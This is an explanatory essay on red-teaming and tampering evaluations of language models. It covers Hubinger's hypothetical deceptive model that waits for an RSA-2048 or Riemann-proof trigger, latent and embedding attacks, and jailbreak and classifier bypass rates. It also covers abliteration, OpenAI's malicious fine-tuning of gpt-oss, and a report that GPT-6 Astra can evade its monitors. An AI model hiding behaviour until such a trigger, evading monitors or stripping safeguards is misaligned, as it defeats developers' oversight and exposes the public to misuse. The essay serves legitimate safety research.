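The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. One of Hubinger's examples is a model that misbehaves once the year is 2030. A tester can type a false date, but can't supply that year's news if the model looks for it. Another example is a model that misbehaves when shown a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. RSA-2048 is known to have factors, but in 2019 nobody knew whether this proof existed, so an adversary could not show that a bad input was possible. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge,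 working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. A model with that trigger would have passed every prompt test for seven years after Hubinger's essay, but could now fail one.

These triggers are artificial, and nobody expects a developer to build one in, but Hubinger was concerned that training might produce something similar by accident. If a model had learned to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and to behave well while training might still correct it, its best strategy would be to wait for a sign its developers could not fake before acting on that goal.

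Testing has trouble even with a model that has no trigger and simply fails at random now and then. Hubinger assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before testing and that the model then behaved acceptably $n$ times. The probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 50% in the next million uses and about 99% in the next hundred million. These estimates assume that later uses resemble the tests, which would be false if a later use contained a trigger that the tests didn't.

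### From descriptions to activations

Since the adversary can't find the prime factors of RSA-2048, Christiano proposed asking it only for a description, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An evaluator then judges what the model would do if it received an input matching that description. This method is called relaxed adversarial training.

Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. A good model should find it easy enough to behave acceptably on all of them, and an adversary facing a bad model should find it easy to come up with one that exposes it. These pull in opposite directions. The broader the descriptions an adversary may use, the easier its job, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" would condemn any model at all. Christiano would have ruled such descriptions out. Hubinger weights each description $\alpha$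 by how likely it is to come true while the model is in use:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

If the primes have a 10% chance of appearing and the model would certainly misbehave if given them, that description scores 0.1. A description that fits one input in a billion scores at most $10^{-9}$, however badly the model would behave on that input.

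The second factor is the difficult one, because the evaluator can't run the model on an input that nobody can write and has to work out the answer from the model's internals. Hubinger's evaluator is a strengthened version of the model, with humans involved at least at the start. The plan depends heavily on how good the evaluator's tools for understanding the model are.

Adam Jermyn suggested in 2022 that the adversary could change the model's internals without fully understanding them. The adversary doesn't need the primes if it can find where the model represents them. Later groups, including Sheshadri's, developed this proposal for latent adversarial training into a practical method.

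A small example shows how much easier that can be. Suppose the early layers compute a number $s$, which is 1 if the text contains the primes and 0 if it doesn't, and the later layers misbehave whenever

$$b = 10s - 5$$

is above 0. Every prompt that anyone can write gives $s = 0$ and $b = -5$. A gradient-guided prompt search gets no help, because swapping one wrong number for another leaves $s$ at 0. But the gradient of $b$ with respect to $s$ is 10 whatever the prompt, and an attacker who can change $s$ directly only has to raise it above 0.5.

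A real model might spread $s$ over thousands of activations or disguise it. Jermyn thought the method could stop deceptive behaviour from forming but would probably fail against a model that had already learned to hide it well.

The adversary can also have too much freedom. By changing the last layer enough, it can make any model write any word. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping it away from the last few layers and limiting both the size of its changes and the share of activations it can change, to perhaps 10% of a layer. Christiano had already raised the possibility of letting an adversary control part of a model's computation, and had noted the same difficulty, that it should be able to cause any failure that could arise naturally without being able to cause failures trivially. Current latent attacks limit the size of the changes to try to meet both conditions.

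In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to failures of every kind, including new jailbreaks and rare accidents. They say explicitly that the threat is "not an attacker that has access to the latent space", meaning the activations. They expect latent attacks to find unforeseen failures because a model's deeper layers represent text in a more compressed and abstract form than the input does, so one change there may correspond to many different prompts.

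Casper's group acknowledges that some of the activations such an attack reaches correspond to no possible input. They see this as part of the method's value, since an attack confined to known inputs would find only known kinds of failure. As a precaution, they kept the altered activations within the range of values that occurred in the same batch of examples without the attack. That rules out absurdly large values but still allows combinations of ordinary values that no text produces.

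### Safety factors and Kerckhoffs's principle

In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) complains that language models remain good at "things that we try very hard to make them bad at" and borrows a remedy from engineering. Engineers may design a building to carry five times the greatest load they expect, which is a safety factor of five. Che and colleagues argue for tampering attacks on the same grounds. A model that withstands more than its users can do to it has some margin against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Casper hopes such tests will also help developers estimate how many failures they have missed.

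The analogy justifies wanting a margin, but it doesn't give a way to measure one. Load is measured in tonnes, and a floor that holds 50 tonnes will hold 10. Prompts and altered activations have no common unit, so nobody can say that a model has a safety factor of five. An attack that looks stronger may also just be a different kind of attack, much as an earthquake can collapse a floor that carries five times its expected load.

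A second argument comes from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Attacker Moves Second* applies this principle to language models, arguing that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. Its results show how misleading weaker tests can be. Most of the 12 published defences it examined had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds that secrecy is poor protection, because people have often broken models they could not look inside, and more capable AI systems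 might be better at it.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports only part of what these testers do. It assumes that the attacker knows the system, which for a language model means knowing the weights and gradients, but not that the attacker can alter it. The principle is therefore a good reason to attack a closed model with a gradient-guided prompt search such as GCG, but not by itself a reason to change the model's activations or weights.

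The RSA-2048 example gives that reason. Without the two primes, a tester can't trigger the bad behaviour with a prompt, even if they know everything else about the model. To see the behaviour, they have to manipulate the model's internals.

### Whether embedding attacks set an upper bound

A prompt test gives a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Extra power would give an upper bound if it included everything that a user can do, and with embedding attacks it can. The model looks up every token in its embedding table before doing anything else, so a prompt of $n$ tokens is also a list of $n$ vectors. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $E(x)$ the list of vectors for prompt $x$, $d$ the number of entries in each vector, and $h$ the harm in the reply. Then

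$$\max_{x \in V^n} h(E(x)) \;\le\; \sup_{e \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} h(e).$$

The right-hand side is the ceiling, the most harm that any list of $n$ vectors can cause or approach. If the ceiling is low, no prompt of $n$ tokens can do serious harm, so testers don't have to try all $10^{102}$ possible prompts when $n = 20$.

Suppose a toy model reads one embedding with two numbers and refuses as long as

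$$s(e) = 1 + (e_1 - 3)^2 + e_2^2$$

is above 0. Squares are never negative, so $s$ is at least 1 for every vector. The model refuses every token, and we know this without having seen its vocabulary.

The argument works only if the attacker can change everything that a user could change. Schwinn's attack keeps the request fixed, so it covers every suffix with as many tokens as the attack has free vectors, but not a prompt that translates the request or disguises it as a story. Limiting the size of the changes can also exclude prompts that a user could type. For example, two tokens with the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are a distance of 2 apart, so an attacker who starts at one and may move by only 1 can't reach the other. A universal attack covers universal prompts but not a prompt tailored to a single request.

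| Attack | Prompts it is sure to cover |
|---|---|
| All input vectors free, no size limit | every prompt of the same length |
| Free vectors after a fixed request | that request followed by any suffix of the same length |
| Changes to activations within a size limit | only prompts whose activations fall within the limit |
| Fine-tuning or pruning | none |

Even the kind of attack in the top row doesn't give a guarantee, because testers can't compute the ceiling and can only search for it and report the best attack they find. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ceiling might be 0.9 and the search might reach only 0.2, while some prompt reaches 0.6. Neither the prompt nor the search result can exceed the ceiling, but either can be higher than the other.

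This gap is large for tokens but smaller for embeddings, which are much easier to search. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that GCG uses 500 steps with 512 trial runs each, or 256,000 runs, to find one 20-token suffix, and that skilled people still routinely outdo automated attacks. But the paper also recalls the history of image classifiers, whose inputs vary almost continuously, as embeddings do. Researchers kept breaking published defences for these classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks, and a defence that withstood one gradient search often failed against a slightly different one.

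For the RSA-2048 model, the inequality holds but doesn't help the tester. The digits of the two primes have embeddings like any other text, so the set of possible attacks includes the prompt that triggers the failure, but no gradient at the input points towards it. An attack on the activations can trigger the failure directly. But without a size limit, such an attack can make almost any model misbehave, and a limit strict enough to prevent that may also exclude states that real prompts produce. The tester therefore has to give up either the guarantee that a pass covers all real prompts or the chance of finding a failure that is meaningful.

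These tests can also miss attacks that rely on length. An attack with 20 free vectors covers prompts of 20 tokens, but users can send far longer ones, and Casper and colleagues list very long prompts among known jailbreak methods. In a conversation, an attacker can also adapt each message to the model's last reply. A whole conversation is still one sequence of tokens, so an attack with enough free vectors would cover it in principle. But with 4,096 numbers per vector, covering 20 tokens means optimising about 82,000 numbers, and covering 20,000 tokens means optimising about 82 million. Still, Che and colleagues found that single-message tampering attacks predicted the success of a multi-turn attack fairly well, though on only nine models.

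Fine-tuning attacks produce a new model rather than a prompt, and a prompt that defeats the original model may have no equivalent change to the weights. Any bound these attacks give therefore has to be empirical. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. Against prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from most of the team, the figure was 60 of 65. That is a good record for a cautious estimate, but all 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and the exceptions show that the bound isn't mathematically guaranteed.

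### What follows from a pass and from a fail

A prompt attack is conclusive only if it succeeds, because after a failure another prompt might still work. An exact upper bound on the harm that embedding inputs can cause would be conclusive only if it were low, which would show that no prompt of the covered length can do harm. A high bound would leave open whether any prompt comes close to it.

Real tests don't give exact bounds, so a pass shows only that a particular search, with a given number of free vectors and steps, found nothing. How much evidence this provides about prompts depends on how well the same search works on models known to misbehave, which is the calibration that Kaur recommends. If an embedding attack broke comparable models within about ten steps but failed to break a new one after several thousand, that would be good evidence about prompts of similar length and weaker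 evidence about much longer ones. A pass against fine-tuning is also evidence about prompts, but only if the pattern in the Llama 3 experiments holds for the model being tested.

A failed test shows that the model produces the behaviour with the attacker's changes. It doesn't show that a prompt could do the same, let alone that somebody will find one. The case for acting on the failure anyway is a judgement about which mistake is worse. Responding to a false alarm wastes time and money on extra safeguards, while ignoring a real warning may lead to the irreversible kind of failure that worried Christiano. The argument is strong if the behaviour is helping someone make a pathogen, but weak if it is telling offensive jokes.

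So far, evaluators have had few passing results to draw conclusions from. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, and the strongest attack against each raised the model's score on hazardous biology by at least 8 percentage points.

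## The case that these tests are too pessimistic

The failure of all eight unlearning methods could be a warning about the methods or a sign that the tests are too hard. Critics who say the tests are too hard are mostly thinking of hosted models, which people use through a provider's website or programming interface. Few of them dispute that someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it.

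### Users who can only send text

Much jailbreak research assumes an attacker who types prompts and reads the replies. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) treats this as the realistic case even for open-weight models, as long as a company runs them for its customers. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude fine-tuning and prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. They want to study failures that come from "the model's own behavior, rather than from external manipulations". This is a reasonable point about responsibility, because a tester who changes a model's weights until it gives harmful answers is testing a model that the developer never released.

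However, the survey includes attackers who use gradients to search for a prompt, and six of the 34 attacks it lists need white-box access. So Xu and colleagues allow an attacker to read the model's internals but not to change them. A gibberish suffix is arguably as much an external manipulation as a prefilled reply, but any user can type the suffix.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had earlier objected even to giving the attacker gradients. They traced the white-box standard to research on image classifiers, where the attacker knows everything about the defence but may change the image only too slightly for people to notice. They argue that neither assumption suits language models. Nobody inspects prompts by eye, so there is little reason to keep the changes small. Providers such as OpenAI keep their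 weights secret, so on this view outsiders can't run a white-box attack on those models, and anyone who does have a model's weights can fine-tune the safety training away without needing a clever prompt.

They therefore consider white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" and recommend testing against a gray-box attacker, who can't see the model's weights or important parts of the defence, such as the filters. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID already depend largely on secret parameters for their security.

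Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model, which usually destroyed the suffixes that GCG had found. Against Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. In a white-box attack on a different paraphraser, Llama 2, they found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. So paraphrasing fails by the white-box standard. They expected the attack to be harder for someone who couldn't see the paraphraser, but they didn't measure how much harder.

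A model may fail these tests only because the attacker has access that users lack. A common reply to this objection is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) notes that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and look only at the loss. This is a good reason to trust a pass, but it doesn't show that users could cause the same failures.

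White-box access matters less for prompt searches than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who runs a search like GCG's but picks the candidate changes at random. Without gradients, the search needs more trials, but it can reach the same prompts. It still needs a score for comparing candidates, and providers increasingly withhold the token probabilities that could supply one. But customers of a fine-tuning service may be able to use the training loss it reports instead. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an attack, Fun-tuning, that guides a prompt search this way.

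The objection is therefore weak against gradient-guided prompt search, where white-box access mainly saves computing time. It is much stronger against embedding attacks, latent perturbations and fine-tuning. An embedding attack, for example, can use vectors that match no word, which a user can't type however much computing time they have.

### Filters, monitoring and bans

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a weapon has to get past the provider's other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check for dangerous content, later analysis of conversations, and action against the people responsible.

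Anthropic gives figures for its classifiers in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first generation of classifiers in place. So about one in twenty of the attacks that got past the model also got past the classifiers:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filters miss it} \mid \text{model complies}) \approx 0.86 \times 0.051 \approx 0.044$$

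If the model never refused, the first factor would be 1 and the result would rise only to 5.1%, provided the classifiers still caught the same share. A tester who removes the model's refusals and reports a success rate near 100% has left out the classifiers, which blocked most of these jailbreaks.

Developers consider the whole system when they define the attacker they need to stop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) focuses on people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that AI would mostly help with long, failure-prone processes that require repeated questions, so the safeguards target universal jailbreaks. Anthropic did not design them to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for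 sarin, and its announcement also excludes non-universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes the most likely attacker as a non-expert who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and gets them with an effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet. Anthropic is less worried about attacks that work only briefly or make the answers worse. It also considers attackers who find or buy a secret jailbreak, misuse a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, or steal the weights, but rates them all as less likely. Of these, only those who steal the weights have the access that a tampering test assumes.

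The same weights can also power products with very different risks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Anthropic had released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, when Fable 5's classifiers detected a cybersecurity task, they switched the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable performed about as well as Opus on such tasks. A fine-tuning attack on the shared weights would give the same result for both products, even though their users could get very different help from them.

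The best reply is that the outer layers of defence also fail, sometimes for months before anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later used a Claude model to check everything they had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low. It has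 since raised that rating to low.

Even working classifiers let some attacks through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so providers need to catch persistent attackers as well as block individual messages. Government testers working with Anthropic built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (2026) that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to.

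OpenAI evidently doesn't regard the other layers as a substitute for a robust model, because it also trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These failures are a good reason to test the model without its filters, but a weaker reason to fine-tune it first, because Anthropic's contractors, like other users, could only send it prompts. A jailbreak test on the unfiltered model would be a more direct measure of what they could have obtained than a fine-tuning attack.

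### When every model fails

A test that every model fails can't show which model is safer. Jain and colleagues thought research on image classifiers had already reached this point. No one had achieved perfect white-box robustness, even against small changes to an image, and they saw little left to learn from another defence failing. If fine-tuning eventually breaks almost any language model, a pass-or-fail fine-tuning test is just as uninformative.

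A test can also measure how much effort the attack took. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting how much computation attackers can use, counted in runs of the model, and allowed 513,000 runs in their own experiments. They also asked whether one could prove that breaking a given defence takes some minimum amount of computation. For fine-tuning, the equivalent measure is the number of training steps or examples. In Qi's experiment, fine-tuning broke Llama 2's safeguards within six steps. If a second model's safeguards lasted 600 steps, both models would have failed the test, but the second would be harder to attack in this way.

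Prompt tests have the opposite problem with the best-defended models. FAR.AI's test, for example, can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither failed it. Their developers could compare them by counting the fine-tuning steps needed to undo each model's safety training.

Such a ranking could still mislead. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested 11 models against 20 prompt attacks and found that a low success rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out a disguised request. Similarly, a model damaged by fine-tuning can look safe because it no longer produces anything useful. They also found that leaving out one method could reverse the ranking of whole attack categories, much as Young's results depended on the choice of edit. A credible ranking therefore needs several kinds of attack and a check that the altered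 model can still do ordinary tasks.

### The cost of preparing for unlikely attacks

Jain and colleagues also measured what some defences cost. One was a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 10,000, as it might for gibberish. A short suffix can have little effect on the average over a long prompt, so a second version of the filter checked ten tokens at a time.

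Both versions of the perplexity filter caught nearly all the GCG suffixes. The researchers then attacked the filter with full knowledge of it, adding perplexity to the loss to favour more natural text. At the strongest setting at which the attack still worked, only 20% of the suffixes got past the second version. But that version also blocked about 9% of ordinary requests, which they considered too many for real use. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of ordinary replies by roughly 10 to 15%. When they trained a model against harmful answers, it began repeating the same word in reply to almost everything.

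Commercial safeguards have similar drawbacks. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, so they block some harmless requests. It later decided that its biology safeguards had been too cautious. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85%, with far fewer interruptions for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results.

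Critics question whether stopping attacks that hardly anyone carries out justifies such drawbacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade one. It adds that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and do little good in that field. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and argues that existing security techniques outside machine learning could largely have dealt with them. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes, and in many respects finds compelling, the broader criticism that restricting models can hold back useful applications while doing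 little to prevent harm.

People also misuse hosted models in more ordinary ways. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report covers scams, surveillance, influence operations and other misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Engineers who work on making a model resist retraining have less time for these problems.

But these drawbacks come from defences, and running a test doesn't oblige anyone to adopt a defence. Fable's safety margin, for instance, protects against typed requests and is unrelated to tampering tests. A developer whose model fails a fine-tuning test can vet its fine-tuning customers or guard the weights better, without making the model refuse more. The tests can also be cheap, as those of Schwinn's and Arditi's groups were. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that no model may be released until it passes, because developers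 might then have to make the model less useful.

The lack of known gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers who can get what they want with a simple trick have no reason to compute gradients. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which is based on evaluations of deployed systems, observes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. As simple tricks stop working against the best-protected models, past attacks become a poorer guide to what attackers will try.

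### Misuse risk and depth of suppression

Critics often claim both that tampering tests overstate the risk of misuse and that they reveal nothing about how deeply training has suppressed a behaviour. For hosted models, the objections about limited access and layered safeguards support the first claim well. They don't support the second, because filters and user limits don't change what a model's weights encode.

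In its February report, Anthropic acknowledges that many well-known universal jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them. It still rated the risk of its own models contributing to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", largely because of the classifiers. Anthropic later corrected the rating to "low" because it discovered a gap in the classifiers' coverage, although the models' weights had not changed.

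The risk can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (2026) rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today it rates zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

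Suppose two hosted models, A and B, have refused every harmful request anyone has typed. Six steps of fine-tuning make A answer such requests, while B needs 6,000. As long as users can only send text and no successful prompt exists for either model, both carry the same low risk. A tester who called A dangerous because of the fine-tuning result would overstate the risk from its current users.

Now suppose the provider starts a fine-tuning service that allows 100 steps and doesn't check the training data. Customers can undo A's safeguards, but the same kind of training doesn't undo B's. The original weights haven't changed, so the test had measured a real difference between the models even when it made no difference to users.

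The number of steps measures depth only for that kind of attack, and only if the training brings out what the model already encoded instead of teaching it something new. Within those limits, a provider that knows model A fails after six steps can check its customers' training data from the start, before anyone is at risk.

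## Who can really carry out such attacks

To tamper with a model, an attacker needs either its weights or paid access to a provider's fine-tuning service. Attackers can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they would have to steal those of a closed one. Critics of tampering tests are mostly thinking of users who can do none of these things.

### How good open-weight models are in late 2026

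Attackers have more to gain from tampering with open-weight models now that these models are no longer weak. The models are also very popular. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models from Chinese developers in August 2026. In October, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it would publish the full weights by 4 November.

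When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, it also published scores for its main competitors. The table gives the best score in each group on five of the tests. The previous generation is GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Best closed model, previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 | 69.2 |
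| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific tasks) | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Open-weight models score about as high as the best closed models on the two public programming tests, but only half as high on the scientific tasks and less than a third as high on the very long ones. They still beat the previous generation of closed models on all five tests. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, but it had no reason to inflate Kimi's scores, and its figures for Kimi are close to Moonshot's own. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Amazon measured 63.3%.

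None of these tests measures help with weapons or break-ins. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and the UK AI Security Institute examined the hacking skills of an earlier model, Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards also didn't stop it from helping develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. So an attacker can download a model that is useful for hacking and will help with it, though not the most capable one.

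### How altered copies spread

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of attacker in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Ordinary users do not change the model's weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single machine with methods such as LoRA. Professional teams can fine-tune all the weights. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

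Tse and colleagues stress that these groups matter more in combination than separately. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Suppose 500 teams are capable of this, and each has an independent 1% chance of publishing an altered copy. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

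A developer therefore can't take much comfort from the fact that hardly any of its users know how to fine-tune a model.

Many people have already published altered copies of models. "Abliterated" models are ones whose refusals someone has edited out of the weights. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026). Free software can now do this editing automatically in a few minutes. The LessWrong post *what does abliteration actually cost* reports that one altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had around 216,000 downloads.

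These numbers show that people tamper with models, but they are weak evidence of how much harm results. One person or automated system can download a model many times, and some users have good reasons for wanting a model that never refuses, such as cybersecurity research. Since the models run on private machines, their developers can't see what anyone asks. NPR found only anecdotes of misuse. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

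Size is a more serious obstacle with the largest models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has 117 billion weights, most of them stored in about 4.25 bits each, and fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights. At the same level of compression, it would need

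$$\frac{3 \times 10^{12} \times 4.25}{8} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 20 such processors just to hold the weights. Fine-tuning takes considerably more. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest models the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That seems right for now, but hardware costs are a weak safeguard. Attackers can rent processors by the hour, and a group that has altered a large model can sell access to people who could never run it themselves.

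### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Developers usually report how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain before using. They call their alternative malicious fine-tuning.

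The attacker OpenAI had in mind is a person or group that has technical expertise, can collect specialised data, and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars ("7 figures USD in GPU hours"), but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI's own training run took. By comparison, removing a refusal direction from a 70-billion-weight model cost Arditi's group under five dollars.

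OpenAI's researchers simulated this attacker with the company's best reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The ordinary fine-tuning described so far instead trains the model to imitate examples.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it did as well as before on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This was expected, since earlier groups had removed refusals from many other models. It meant that the safety of the release couldn't depend on refusals, so the important question became how much harm gpt-oss could do if it never refused.

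In separate training runs, they tried to make the model as skilled as possible in biology and in hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public and private data, including the WMDP questions and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They then compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusal training so that its score would represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it.

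| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge from laboratory practice | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Essay questions on creating a biological threat | lower | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | lower | clearly higher |

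On the essay questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In four further tests that the non-profit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, it performed on average about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing.

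Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises where players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In more realistic simulated networks, every model they tested failed every task without hints.

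The original gpt-oss had never refused in these hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach. Retrying would help a patient attacker, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

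OpenAI used the results to assess whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the company's "High" level of capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would add much to the dangerous biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained itself, so OpenAI judged the added risk to be small. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model, and that OpenAI also considers factors such as likely attackers and available safeguards. The company did not release the retrained versions.

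### What the gpt-oss tests left out

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so their comparison is unfair to gpt-oss and errs on the side of caution. Retraining would probably have raised the rivals' scores, and releasing gpt-oss would then have added even less to what attackers could already download.

Other limitations make the results too reassuring. The training datasets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills; the hacking data, for instance, contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The researchers gave the model only simple tools and did not try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who did any of this better might get a more dangerous model.

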